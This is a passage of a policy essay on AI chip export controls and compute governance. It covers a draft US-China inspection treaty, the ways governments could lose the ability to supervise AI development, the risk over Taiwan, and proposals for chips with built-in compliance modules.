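A policy that delays China's AI development can also make that development harder to supervise. A cloud company can observe roughly how customers use its chips and can cut off their access. If Chinese developers turn to smuggled or Huawei chips instead, no foreign company can do either. For similar reasons, Barnett recommends that governments encourage small buyers to rent chips remotely rather than own them.

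Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. According to the Chinese account reported by NDTV, Trump and Xi promised greater cooperation on AI when they met in November 2026. Letting each other's inspectors into data centres would require far more trust than making that promise.

### How governments could lose control

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett considers which developments would make this kind of supervision impossible and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. He helped write the draft treaty, so his paper is not an independent assessment of it. The table gives some of his judgements.

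| Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Too many existing chips are in unknown places | With difficulty |
| Many more suppliers can make AI chips | With difficulty |
| Developers can train one model across many small groups of chips | With difficulty |
| Better methods keep reducing the compute needed | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
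| Countries refuse inspections | Yes |

His definition of a dangerous model includes one that could greatly speed up development of a more dangerous successor. Once such a model exists, inspectors also have to find the few chips needed to run it. Its developer could delete it but could not prove that no copies remained. The best models with published weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

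Barnett gives no date for losing control and thinks governments may recognise the critical point only after they have passed it. But a rough calculation shows how much depends on the pace of research. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ a year, so the compute needed would have to fall 200-fold before they could train the model in a year. If it falls to a third each year, this takes

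ln 200 / ln 3 = 4.8 years

If the compute required falls to a tenth each year, it takes 2.3 years. At the highest rate in the earlier table, 60-fold a year, it takes only 1.3 years. Effective research restrictions would lengthen these times. The actual times could also be longer because some efficiency improvements appear only at large scale.

Better methods of distributed training could end control much sooner. In principle, 200 hidden groups of 16 chips, or 3,200 chips in total, could complete the same run in a year without any improvement in efficiency. That is about half a per cent of the H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. At present, slow connections between the groups would make this much less efficient. Barnett would tighten controls on chipmaking machines and start tracking chips now, before governments have decided whether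 they want a treaty. These measures cost relatively little if governments never use them, and chips are hard to find once they have spread around the world.

### Retaliation and self-sufficiency

China has threatened countermeasures over the rule on rented chips, and these could include withholding minerals. The truce over rare earths runs only until 10 January 2027, Tom's Hardware reports. China has also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. NDTV reports that the suspension expires in November 2026, which matches China's original announcement, while Tom's Hardware gives November 2027.

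Supporters of the controls can reply that retaliation would also hurt China, by ending a truce it values and encouraging other countries to open their own mines and refineries. Garcia Herrero thinks China should hold off to preserve the truce. But the United States is vulnerable for now. Trump said in November 2026 that the country would have all the rare earths it needed within ten months, although MP Materials does not expect to open its large new magnet factory until 2028.

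Another objection is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. After the November announcement, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5 and 6.8 per cent, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent, according to NDTV Profit. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt the developers and help the chipmakers. But China kept out most H200s when it could have had them, so relaxing the controls would not necessarily slow Chinese chipmaking.

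### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. Chip controls could make a war there more attractive to China by reducing what it would lose if the factories closed. Suppose American developers add 70 units of compute a year, 60 of them from Taiwan, while Chinese developers add ten, only one of them from Taiwan. If a war closed the factories, the Americans would add ten units a year and the Chinese nine. China would lose one unit a year, but the American lead in new compute would fall from 60 units a year to one.

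China would lose far more from a war over Taiwan than it could gain in AI. It would lose much of its foreign trade and might also have to fight the United States. This is a better reply than the usual one, which is that China could not use captured chip factories because they need foreign machines, spare parts and engineers. The usual reply is a good argument against invading to seize the chip industry, but it does not apply to a government that would be satisfied with seeing the industry destroyed. China also claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there.

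No direct evidence shows that the controls have made an attack more likely. The danger would grow if Chinese leaders came to believe that an American lead in AI would soon become permanent, the outcome some supporters of denial hope for. In 1941 Japan's leaders likewise thought that waiting would only weaken them. The United States can reduce the danger by making more chips elsewhere and by leaving China some access to compute, although more access would also delay China less.

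Taiwan also complicates the draft treaty, because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

### Concentrated power and governed access

Control of compute can give a few governments power over everyone else. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a council that initially consisted of the United States and China would oversee every large group of AI chips, and either country could veto a decision. They keep the council small so that it can act quickly, and would add members later. They acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring, but argue that without a treaty, a single company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to come soon, but otherwise the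 treaty would give two governments great power to prevent a distant danger.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more concerned about countries that have few chips. He argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips, unofficial software and foreign providers with less oversight. He cites a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their employees used prohibited AI tools, which is weak evidence of how governments and laboratories behave. Chip smuggling is better evidence that demand moves elsewhere, though it does not show that restrictions increase the total risk.

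Gomes proposes instead that chips be sold widely with secure modules built in. The modules would keep a signed record of any large training run and tie the most capable models to approved machines, which would make unauthorised copies harder to run. Chips would also have to send regular compliance reports, and any that missed one would lose some capabilities. Manufacturers could sell the chips in more countries, and governments would learn more about how people used them.

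These rules would make training more visible but would not prevent it, so anyone who wants to stop superintelligence would still need the treaty's limits. The rules also would not affect weights that developers have already published. Chips without the modules would remain in use for years. Existing methods of secure computing mostly work on ordinary processors, which ran AI models about 12 times more slowly than graphics chips in a study that Gomes cites.

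Some buyers would also refuse chips that a foreign government could monitor or limit. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that the H20 contained a hidden way to track or disable it, which the company denied. Countries without a chip industry have less choice and may be more willing to accept such controls. Gomes proposes letting several countries set the rules together, which might make buyers more willing to accept the chips but would leave each government with less leverage.
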